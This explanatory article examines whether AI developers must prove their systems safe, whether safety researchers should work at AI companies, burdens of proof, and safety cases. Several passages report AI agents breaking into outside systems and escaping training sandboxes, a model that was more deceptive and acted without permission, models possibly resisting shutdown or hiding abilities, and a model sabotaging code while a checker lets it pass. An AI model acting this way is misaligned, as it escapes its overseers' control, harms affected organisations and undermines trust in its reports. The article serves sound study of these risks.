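# AI developers' duty to make their systems safe, and whether to do safety work inside AI companies

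## The two questions and how they are connected

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also employ many of the people who try to keep it from doing harm. This raises two moral questions. The first is whether the companies have a duty to show that their systems are safe, and to do and pay for the work that makes them safe. The second is whether someone who worries about the dangers of AI is justified in taking a safety job at one of the leading companies.

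Both questions became pressing in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) got into other organisations' computers without authorisation. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between July and September, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Condon's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reports that OpenAI halted training in September for the second time in three months. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. Employees had called for a slower pace in a July letter, and by November staff at OpenAI and Anthropic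 were asking whether some unreleased models would ever be safe to release, according to an Axios report relayed by Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

### Frontier companies, safety work and capabilities work

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Which companies qualify changes over time. The summer 2024 revision of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, listed Meta among the leaders and Mistral and xAI as contenders.

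Safety work is work whose main aim is to reduce harm from AI systems. It includes interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It also includes safeguards against misuse, the rules a company follows before it releases a model, and security, such as preventing theft of a model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine how the model operates). A large part of safety work is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Looser definitions, such as the one in WPXI, add human values to human intentions. A system that is aligned in the narrow sense can still be dangerous if it faithfully serves a malicious user.

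Capabilities work mainly makes AI systems more capable, or brings more capable systems sooner. The clearest example is training larger models on more data with more computing power. 80,000 Hours also counts sales, fundraising, marketing and operations, because they help the company succeed and so speed up its AI development. By that definition, the great majority of jobs at a frontier company are capabilities work.

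People in the field dispute where the line runs, partly because one definition goes by the purpose of the work and the other by its effects, so the same work can meet both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots, is an example. People compare a model's answers and mark the better one. A second program learns from these judgements to predict which answers people will prefer, and further training then pushes the model towards answers that score well. Researchers widely count this as an alignment technique, and it has helped developers to control their models. But a system that does what people want is also a better product. It attracts users, and others build on it, so the method has arguably sped up the whole field and shortened the time left for dealing with the dangers. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but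 concedes that it is very controversial which research has reduced risk and which has increased it.

### How safety research came to sit inside the companies

In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an August 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagined a world in which oil companies and environmental activists belong to one community. Exxon and Shell do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club do "fossil fuel safety", and they all go to the same parties. He wrote that AI already works like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, then the two biggest capabilities companies.

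This seems odd to an outsider because many people in AI safety believe that AI with the wrong aims could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to give it the right ones, and that the best hope is to delay the most powerful systems until somebody does. One might expect people who believe this to fight the companies, or at least to lobby for rules that slow them down. Alexander reported that the question he got most often from readers of his posts on AI safety was why people in the field did not do more of this.

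Part of his answer is that people who worried about AI founded the companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that it might be best to pause as superintelligence gets close, so that researchers can study the systems in minute detail. OpenAI's founders spoke of how much damage human-level AI could do if it were misused or badly designed. Anthropic began in 2021, when seven people left OpenAI over differences related to safety.

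In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that by 2016 he was working on AI's risks and asking himself whether to be in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended heavily on the choices of those who build the technology, so a careful company could lower it, both through its own models and by setting an example that rivals would have to match. He also admits that this plan has a difficulty, because the example carries more weight if the company leads, but a company that leads speeds up the field.

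Money and access then drew researchers who weren't founders to the AI companies. Less than a decade ago, a university could afford the handful of graphics processors, the chips on which AI models run, needed to train a language model. By 2025 a frontier model took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The companies also keep their best models closed, so outside researchers often cannot study how the most capable systems work internally. Most academics regarded alignment as a fringe subject until quite recently, and in the early 2010s DeepMind gave people who cared about it time, resources and prestige that universities did not.

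Some safety research is still done outside the companies. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research do a good deal of it with donors' money, and academic interest has grown. Working at a company also does not guarantee access to its models. According to Transformer, access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, told the publication that many researchers still feel they must be in industry to work on the strongest models. That belief leads people to join companies whether or not it is accurate.

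### Why insiders do not find it odd

Alexander first considers that building AI and making it safe may be complementary, like building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing. Nobody thinks it strange that an aircraft manufacturer employs safety engineers. He calls this analogy only superficially plausible. It fits well if engineers already know roughly how to make AI safe, which the worried researchers deny.

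The argument relies more on competition. A campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those that respond to shame. In 2022 Alexander thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety would take the lead. As a hypothetical, he compared OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040 with Facebook building it in 2044 or China in 2048. OpenAI would at least be willing to try whatever alignment methods existed by then, even if they took extra time and money.

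Alexander also listed what the alliance brought to the safety side. The companies paid for safety teams that did good work, and gave those teams access to the newest models. They were also listening to proposals for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Safety research recruits mostly from AI researchers, who generally like AI research and would not warm to a movement that tried to stop it. He judged the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

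*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, AI Impacts' response to his post, adds that safety researchers and capabilities researchers mostly share a hope for a technological utopia and see AI as the best tool for reaching it, while oil companies and environmentalists have no such common goal. On this view, the two groups in AI disagree about how to get there and how fast, which makes it easier for them to work alongside each other.

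The strength of the argument from competition depends on figures that nobody has. A four-year delay seems not to be worth it if a careless company then wins. But Alexander allowed that the real dates might be 2030 and 2060, in which case thirty more years of alignment research could matter more than who came first. The argument also assumes that companies with a safety culture will act on it when doing so is expensive. Felix de Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, drew a different lesson from his early work in environmental policy. He said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that campaigners should not trust industry or let it set the narrative. The same article reports a fear of "safetywashing", which means presenting work or a company as safer, or as more useful to safety, than it is.

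One premise of the 2022 discussion has since weakened. Alexander treated a push to slow AI down largely as hostile to the companies, though he did imagine them supporting regulation that suited them. In September 2026, the head of one of those companies argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that the prevention of risks has time to keep up. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. A safety researcher who wants less haste can therefore now say so and stay on good terms with their employer. However, Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development, which some of the companies' critics want, as infeasible and undesirable.

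### Four possible pairs of answers

The question about developers has two parts that are easy to confuse. The burden of proof is the duty to supply convincing evidence that a system is safe, and a developer who fails to supply it loses the argument. The burden of solutions is the duty to do, or pay for, the work that solves a safety problem. A developer could spend heavily on research and still convince nobody that its system is safe. It could also meet the burden of proof without having paid for the solution, by showing that a method developed at a university works on its own system.

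Neither burden settles what an individual should do. If a chemical plant has a duty to keep the river clean for the town downstream, it does not follow that any particular chemist must work at the plant, or that it would be wrong for her to do so. Likewise, whether someone answers yes or no to the question of whether AI developers have a duty to make their systems safe, they can consistently answer yes or no to the question of whether to do safety work inside AI companies.

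Two people may agree that AI developers have a duty to make their systems safe but disagree about whether to work for them. One may join a company to do the safety work. The other may stay away because they think the companies created the problem by moving too fast, and that a safety researcher's presence would give them a better reputation than they deserve or better products to sell.

A person who rejects the duty can also take a safety job at an AI company. She may believe that governments should pay for safety research, or that no one in particular owes it, but think she can do the most good where the strongest models are. 80,000 Hours largely gives advice of this kind. It weighs the risks a role would reduce against the progress it would speed up, without relying on any claim about what developers owe. The same reasoning can lead her to turn the job down if she expects to do more good,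 or less harm, elsewhere, such as at a government body like the UK AI Security Institute or at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

### Where the questions meet

If AI developers must solve the safety problems of their own systems, their employees have to do the work, or at least people they fund and permit to do it. Outsiders can do some of it. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators from outside bodies such as METR access like that of employees, so that they can check whether the company follows its safety practices. But evaluators do not usually repair the faults they find, and many faults are in systems that only staff can change.

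OpenAI and Anthropic made repairs of this kind in autumn 2026. OpenAI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in the environments where it trains its models, and the agents found a way to get limited internet access through almost every service they examined. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported in October that the company had patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and then resumed its most advanced training with no internet access. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff* reported that by November Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, most of them from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Engineers who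 had been making Claude more capable could therefore start making it safer without changing employers.

Anyone who believes that developers have a duty to make their systems safe, but that conscientious people should refuse to do this work for them, has to explain who will do it. It might fall to people who worry less about the dangers or to engineers the company reassigns, and they may or may not do it as well. A stricter reply is that a company that cannot find enough able and willing people to make its systems safe should not build them. This position is consistent, but it works only if the company has to stop whenever safety remains unproven. Developers who think their critics should first prove the danger will not accept that condition.

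## Who must prove what: the burden of proof

Suppose nobody can show whether a new AI model is safe or dangerous. Someone still has to decide whether the company may release it. The burden of proof settles such cases, because the side that bears it loses if it fails to convince, even if the other side has proved nothing.

### What the burden consists of

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. Merriam-Webster's *burden of* defines the burden of production as the responsibility to produce enough evidence to support a finding in one's favour. The burden of persuasion is the responsibility to convince whoever decides the facts, such as a judge or jury. *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a summary of the law of evidence, equates the burden of persuasion with the risk of failing to persuade, so the party that carries it loses if the jury remains undecided.

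Nolo, a legal publisher, distinguishes the burden of proof from the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil cases, a claimant need only show that her account is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which EBSCO's *Burden of proof* puts at about 90 to 95% certainty.

A rule for AI therefore has to specify who must provide the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if it is missing. People often argue about who carries the burden and leave the rest unstated. "Developers must prove that their models are safe" could mean that a company has to file a plausible report before each release, or that it may not train a model until it has ruled out disaster almost completely.

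Missing evidence about a model's safety need not lead to a ban, because the developer can release the model with stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two companies that did this in 2025. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent systems could add to existing routes to severe harm, but it treated them as if they could and applied the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further tests would show dangerous knowledge of, for example, chemical or biological weapons.

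The precautionary principle, which European environmental law uses, is related but weaker, because it does not by itself require a developer to prove anything. As *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) explains it, regulators must not put off action solely because they are uncertain how large or likely a risk is. The principle applies when the possible harm is serious or irreversible and inaction is riskier than a proportionate preventive measure.

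### Wasil's argument about clean test results

In 2023 Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, objected to treating a model as safe because an outside team had tested it for dangerous abilities and found no evidence of them. He had heard people say that companies should be free to release models as long as ARC Evals, now called METR, could find nothing wrong with them. Wasil thought that developers should have to provide evidence of safety, and that a government body, or one with government approval, should review it.

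Wasil gave several reasons. The worst outcome, humanity permanently losing control of its future, is far worse than getting the benefits of safe AI a few years or decades late. Tests may also miss the danger, particularly if a model has an incentive to hide what it can do or intends to do. Wasil accepted that AI might progress gradually enough for people to notice failures in time, but he thought it reckless to count on this. Outside testers will also usually have less money, expertise and access than the company whose model they test, so a rule that relies on them to find the danger favours the company.

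A simple calculation shows how much a passed test is worth. Imagine 1,000 models of a certain kind, of which 10% are dangerous. A test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. It therefore flags 60 of the 100 dangerous models and passes the other 40, along with all 900 safe ones. A model that passes is still dangerous with probability

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.94 ≈ 4.3%.

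The test has cut the risk from 10% to 4.3%, but few people would accept a 4.3% chance of a serious disaster from a bridge. To bring the risk below 1%, the test would have to catch about 91% of dangerous models. The rule then determines what happens to the models.

| Rule | Models released | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model counts as safe unless the test finds danger | 940 | 40 | 0 |
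| The developer must show a risk below 5% | 940 | 40 | 0 |
| The developer must show a risk below 1% | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| The same 1% rule, with a test that catches 91% | 909 | 9 | 0 |

Moving the burden to the developer changes nothing here if the standard is 5%, but at 1% it blocks every release, including 900 models that would have done no harm. Among the models that pass, there are 22.5 safe ones for every dangerous one, so releasing them all is worthwhile, on average, only if a dangerous model does less than 22.5 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Someone who expects a dangerous model to cause a fraud wave may accept releasing them all, but someone who expects it to cause human extinction will not.

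The rules also give developers different incentives. If a model counts as safe until someone finds a fault, a company gains nothing by paying for a better test, and with no test at all it could release all 1,000 models. Under the 1% rule it can release nothing until a better test exists, so it has a strong reason to pay for one. Several weak tests could also meet the 1% rule. Three tests that each catch 60% of the dangerous models the others miss would bring the risk down to about 0.7%, but if all three miss the same models, the second and third don't reduce the risk any further.

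For real models, nobody knows either number in this calculation. Someone who thinks 1% of such models are dangerous will put the risk after a pass at 0.4%, while someone who starts at 30% will put it at nearly 15%. The share of dangers that a test catches is also uncertain. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, an Anthropic paper of November 2026 argued that single-prompt tests and counts of how often a model refuses harmful requests may not reveal how the model behaves in real use. A model might refuse a dangerous request at first but comply after a user rephrases it over a long conversation.

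### Why the burden might fall on developers

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made a broader demand in the same year. She thought everyone else now has to prove that advanced AI could be dangerous, and she wanted companies to have to prove that their product is safe instead. To bring this about, she called for a worldwide, open-ended moratorium on developing frontier models until it is safe to proceed. Wasil wrote mainly about existing models, though he expected a full system of regulation to cover training as well.

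Elmore also cared about what people treat as normal. If they take continued development for granted, a pause feels like a loss, but if they start from a world without such systems, the companies have to explain why anyone should build something so risky.

Developers know more about their own models than anyone else, which is one reason to ask them for the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that outside scientists struggle to contribute to discussions of safety standards because they know so much less than the companies. Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* says that even an independent auditor sees only what a company permits, and reports that OpenAI's outside investigators had trouble getting a full dataset and could not question the model involved. But this argument supports only a burden of production, because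 a company could hand over everything it knows and its critics could still have to persuade the regulator.

A stronger reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it creates the risk. Nobody would need evidence about the model's safety if the developer did not build it. The developer can also stop at any point, while the people at risk can only ask it to. But not building the model may deprive patients of a treatment it would have helped to find. That loss matters when setting the standard of proof, but it does not make patients or anyone else responsible for investigating the developer's system.

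Developers also gain from going ahead, so they are poor judges of whether their own evidence is good enough. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from autumn 2026, cites reports that Anthropic planned to raise more than $100 billion by selling shares to the public. The company had also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade, about 80% of it in contracts it could not cancel. A company with those bills has a large incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend pausing. Employees and investors would share in the profits, but Cotra notes that outsiders would suffer from a catastrophe and gain much less from speed.

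Most of those outsiders never agreed to take the risk. A mountaineer may risk her own life on evidence that satisfies nobody else, but a company that endangers a whole town owes the residents more than its own confidence that they are safe. Still, a lack of consent cannot justify a demand for zero risk. Drivers routinely impose small risks on people whose consent they could never get, and societies respond by limiting the risk and requiring insurance. Common Dreams argues that insurance and compensation fail for catastrophic AI, because nobody can pay for such harm afterwards, and concludes that only rules that apply before the harm can work.

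### Objections and replies

Critics of Wasil and Elmore replied that societies have usually let inventors go ahead and imposed controls once the harm became visible, as with DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos. Even for medicines, American law has required proof of safety only since 1938. One critic accepted that AI would eventually need heavy regulation but wanted to wait for concrete harms, because the arguments for danger were mostly theoretical. He also warned against leaving approval to public opinion. In one survey, 47% of Spaniards considered genetically modified food unsafe and 13% safe, despite decades of research and a strong scientific consensus that it is safe.

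The record shows that waiting is common, but leaded petrol and asbestos are poor arguments for it, because both injured people for decades before governments acted. Waiting works best if the early harms are small enough to recover from and visible enough to learn from. Defenders of the burden also pointed out that manufacturers of houses, bridges and children's toys must now meet safety requirements before anyone uses them. The critics answered that those requirements rest on long experience of failures. Some experience of this kind now exists for AI. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 fell far short of a catastrophe, but they were concrete harms, which makes it harder to call the whole concern theoretical.

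Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the burden of proof lies with those who want to halt AI development. Governments do not stop most new technologies, so anyone who asks them to stop this one must show that the benefits would clearly outweigh the harms. She expected a halt to do serious harm. Alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Development would move to secret projects and to countries with looser rules. Chips would keep improving during the halt, so AI could advance suddenly once the halt ended, leaving researchers little time to correct mistakes. She also feared that a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt could become a permanent tyranny.

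Belrose could be right that campaigners must justify a proposed law without refuting Wasil, whose argument is about products. Someone who proposes a law on medicines has to give reasons for it, but the law can then require each manufacturer to show that its drug is safe. Belrose's argument is more of a problem for Elmore, who wants to use a moratorium to shift the burden and so has to show that it would do more good than harm. Elmore accepted that a pause carried a danger of its own, because training methods could go on improving while computing power was limited, and the next large model might then be a sudden leap in capability. She suggested tighter control of chip production, or scheduled increases in the computing power developers may use, and thought the extra time for research would outweigh the danger.

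Another objection is that a demand for proof amounts to a ban. Nobody knows how to prove that a large AI model is safe, so no developer could comply if a regulator took "proof" literally. A regulator that used a looser standard might settle for something that has little to do with safety. It could ask for thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies can afford to produce, or for proof of something narrow, such as that a model never prints a racial slur.

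Some supporters respond by lowering the standard to a burden of evidence, which a company could meet with serious testing and a good explanation of why its training method avoids the danger. Others keep the stricter standard and accept that it could halt development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes rules for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. At set thresholds, the technical teams would have to convince the project's board that going further is safe. If they could not, the project would stop, even if the only reason was that nobody yet knew how to make such a case. The paper concedes that full cases were not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of 2025. So the objection is correct that the strictest standard would halt some development for an unknown time. Whether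 that counts against the standard depends on how likely and how bad one thinks the danger is.

The argument from competition applies here too, because less careful rivals could take the lead if only the most responsible companies accept a heavy burden of proof. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities lets the company take competition into account in a way that makes it more willing to release risky systems. The paper presents this as support for the view that developers will lower their safety standards to keep up with each other unless outside rules stop them.

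This objection is strong against a burden that companies take on voluntarily or that one country imposes alone, but much weaker against a rule that binds every serious competitor, since a careless company would have to stop too. Cotra thinks lasting safety will probably require common technical standards across the industry and across borders. Belrose doubted that governments could agree on anything like this, because each would gain economically and militarily by staying out.

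### Splitting the burden in two stages

Under a compromise, critics must first show that a certain kind of AI can be dangerous. If they do, each developer must show that its own system is not. Criminal law in some jurisdictions treats self-defence similarly. As *§ 4.05 Key Points* explains, the defendant must first produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim.

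This answers the complaint that Wasil and Elmore assume what they need to prove. Someone who has never heard of a nuclear reactor may reasonably ask why a heap of refined ore should worry anyone. But once physicists have explained chain reactions, it would be absurd to wait for an explosion before asking the builders for evidence of safety. The critic who had defended waiting agreed with this division, but he thought it supported model-by-model approval rather than a general pause, since under a pause developers would have to show that AI as such can be safe. A supporter of the pause replied that nuclear weapons treaties do not deal with each model of bomb separately, and that all large neural networks share the same basic fault, which is that nobody understands how they work.

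Most of the argument is then about whether critics have met their part of the burden. They plainly have not for ordinary software, but for frontier models they can rely on the developers' own statements. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic warns investors in its draft prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks and that its own models could resist being shut down. A company that warns investors of such a danger cannot reasonably tell a regulator that it is too speculative to need an answer.

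### Affirmative safety and other industries

*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Wasil and several co-authors, turns the demand into a proposal for regulators. A developer would have to show that its activities keep certain risks below limits that the regulator sets. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for AI systems escaping human control on a large scale, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock from automation. The evidence could come from a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and from the company's security and readiness for emergencies.

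This proposal does not require literal proof because it sets limits above zero, but those limits are still very hard to meet. In the example above, where 10% of models are dangerous, a test would have to catch more than 99.99% of the dangerous ones before a model that passes has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. A workable rule would also have to state whether the limit applies to one model, one company or one year, because small risks add up over many releases.

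*Affirmative safety* takes its model from industries where developers already have to prove that their products are safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. It also wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. Manufacturers of large airliners must satisfy the regulator before an aircraft enters service, and regulators generally want failures that would cause a crash to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

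Medicines must pass several stages of trials, and in the United States a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug. A 1938 law first required evidence of safety, after more than 100 people died after taking an untested liquid antibiotic. Many critics think the agency keeps good drugs from patients for too long. Aviation regulators attract less of this criticism, partly because excessive caution about aircraft mainly costs money, whereas patients can die waiting for a drug. AI resembles medicine in this respect if one expects it to bring large benefits soon.

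An American law of 1976 applied the opposite rule to chemicals. It left tens of thousands of existing substances on the market and required the Environmental Protection Agency to justify any restriction. When the agency tried to ban most uses of asbestos, a court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not justified it well enough, although the dangers of asbestos were well known by then. The European Union shifted the burden to companies in 2007, and they must now supply safety data before they sell chemicals there in quantity. Congress tightened the American rules in 2016, and the agency must now reach a finding on the safety of a new chemical before it goes on sale.

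These comparisons show that a duty to prove safety can work without destroying an industry. They support the same duty for AI less firmly, because the older industries can measure their risks. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from records of pumps in use, and doctors can compare patients who took a drug with those who did not. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that an AI system escapes human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks most companies' claims about this risk are still too vague for an outsider to confirm or refute, and that researchers need to produce much more concrete evidence before anyone can agree on standards.

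## How a developer can show that a system is safe, and who requires it

Engineers often have to judge whether a machine is safe before it has been used long enough to have a record of failures. In aviation, nuclear power and defence, they commonly write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. In 2024, several groups of researchers proposed that frontier AI companies write safety cases too.

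### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Before then, petrochemical and transport companies mostly showed that their products were safe by following design rules, which gave their engineers little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't cover. A safety case has to be about the outcome, so a developer must explain why its test results mean that the system is safe enough, not just report that it ran the best available tests. Buhl and colleagues add that reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise. A regulator that requires this kind of safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer.

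*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer would write a safety case. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the models, the software around them and the staff who review suspicious conversations. It then replaces the vague promise that none of this will cause a catastrophe with specific outcomes to rule out, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers. It also has to defend its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who retrain the model will keep to their contracts.

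A company may run millions of copies of a model, so the developer next divides the whole into smaller systems and argues that each is unlikely to cause any of those outcomes on its own. Finally, the developer considers what the systems could do together. For example, a model that writes software and a model that checks it may each look harmless, but the first could sabotage the software and the second could let the sabotage through.

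The developer also has to state how much risk counts as safe enough. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over the period of use as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the period of use is a year, the second limit is 10,000 times stricter. Both figures are only illustrations, but they show that "safe enough" can mean very different levels of risk.

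A reviewer, who may be a separate team in the company, an outside auditor or a regulator, then looks for flaws in the case. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts also write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that the decision-maker hear both sides as a court would. They also want auditors to keep monitoring the system after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety argument.

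### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer can use into four groups:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause the harm even if nobody restricted or watched it.
- **Control:** the model might be able to cause the harm, but the restrictions around it prevent this.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the harm, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
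- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the system to be safe, because humans can no longer judge it themselves.

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable, and events in 2026 have so far fit that prediction. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's policy. A company can't argue that a model at that level is unable to break into computers, so it has to rely on controls.

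According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), during training the company depends heavily on sealed-off computing environments and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. Alignment matters more once employees and customers use the model, since they give it wider access. The break-in at Hugging Face was a failure of control, and it led OpenAI to conclude that sealing models off is not enough on its own.

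Trustworthiness is harder to establish. A rare kind of request that no test included may set off dangerous behaviour. A model might also behave well only because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought researchers would probably need fundamental advances to rule this out.

### One claim, from top to bottom

Suppose a developer claims that, over the next year, its new model will not give any paying user serious help with making a biological weapon. It chooses an inability argument and asks a red team (people who play the attacker) to work out how users might seek such help. The developer's claim then depends on several smaller claims.

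| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The red team knows the main ways to get dangerous help | A list drawn up with biologists and outside testers | A user finds a way that nobody listed |
| A model that fails the test tasks cannot give that help | Experts' reasons for choosing the tasks | The tasks test textbook knowledge, but beginners mostly need practical advice |
| The model fails the tasks | Its scores, with enough detail for others to repeat the test | The test is too short or the marking is poor |
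| The model would pass if it had the ability | It still fails after the developer retrains it on correct answers | The retraining is too weak to bring out an ability that the model has |
| The model will not gain the ability within the year | A forecast of what better software and prompts will add | A new tool improves the model far more than expected |

Suppose one of the tasks is to explain why a laboratory experiment went wrong. The model solves 30 problems out of 100 and trained biologists solve 60, so the developer reports that the model is well below expert level. But a reviewer might point out that beginners solve only 10, which means the model could still help them a great deal. The score is accurate, but the argument fails because the developer compared the model with experts instead of beginners.

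Small doubts also add up. If the reviewer gives each of the five sub-claims a 95% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

The argument therefore has a 23% chance of failing somewhere. The chance of disaster may be lower, because the model may be harmless for reasons the developer didn't give. But if the limit is one in ten million per year, the reviewer must believe that, even if the argument is wrong, the chance of disaster is below about four in ten million a year (0.0000001 / 0.23). Tests of the model cannot establish this, so the reviewer would have to rely on other knowledge, such as how hard these weapons are to make and how few people try.

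If the model passes the tasks, the developer has to switch to a control argument. The developer might train the model to refuse, add a program that blocks dangerous answers, and suspend suspicious accounts. It must also show that users cannot get round these safeguards and that nobody can steal the weights, since a thief could run the model without the blocking program.

A safety case also expires. Buhl and colleagues' example allows for a year of expected improvements in the software and prompts people use with the model, plus some further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

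### What developers have produced

In 2024, Anthropic published outlines of possible safety cases and stressed that they were only sketches. A full case could easily run to hundreds of pages, and the company thought that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety was probably infeasible. In October 2025, it went further and published a report on whether its existing models might sabotage the work of the people who use them. The company concluded that the risk was very low but not zero, and METR reviewed the report.

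OpenAI's efforts became more formal after the break-in at Hugging Face. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) until it had more evidence of alignment. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and did not quite say that every run must have one.

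Bu (卜) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the documentation and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader, then consider the case, and each of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the case, and wants the results of investigations into serious incidents made public.

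The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by staff or customers. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to release. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety justification, and that the company can halt a task within 35 seconds.

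OpenAI has also acted on bad results. In September it abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this decision and the training guidelines. He thought that fully carrying out the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of where it is now, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

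### Objections to safety cases

An obvious objection to safety cases is that developers judge their own work. OpenAI's reviewers all work for a company that wants the training run to go ahead, and a veto is useful only if somebody is willing to use it. Outsiders would struggle to write the case because they know far less about the model, so the usual answer is to have the developer write it and someone else attack it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund outside red teams, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. OpenAI has a weaker check, because its dissent comes from another team in the same company. In November the company also let in four outside groups, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

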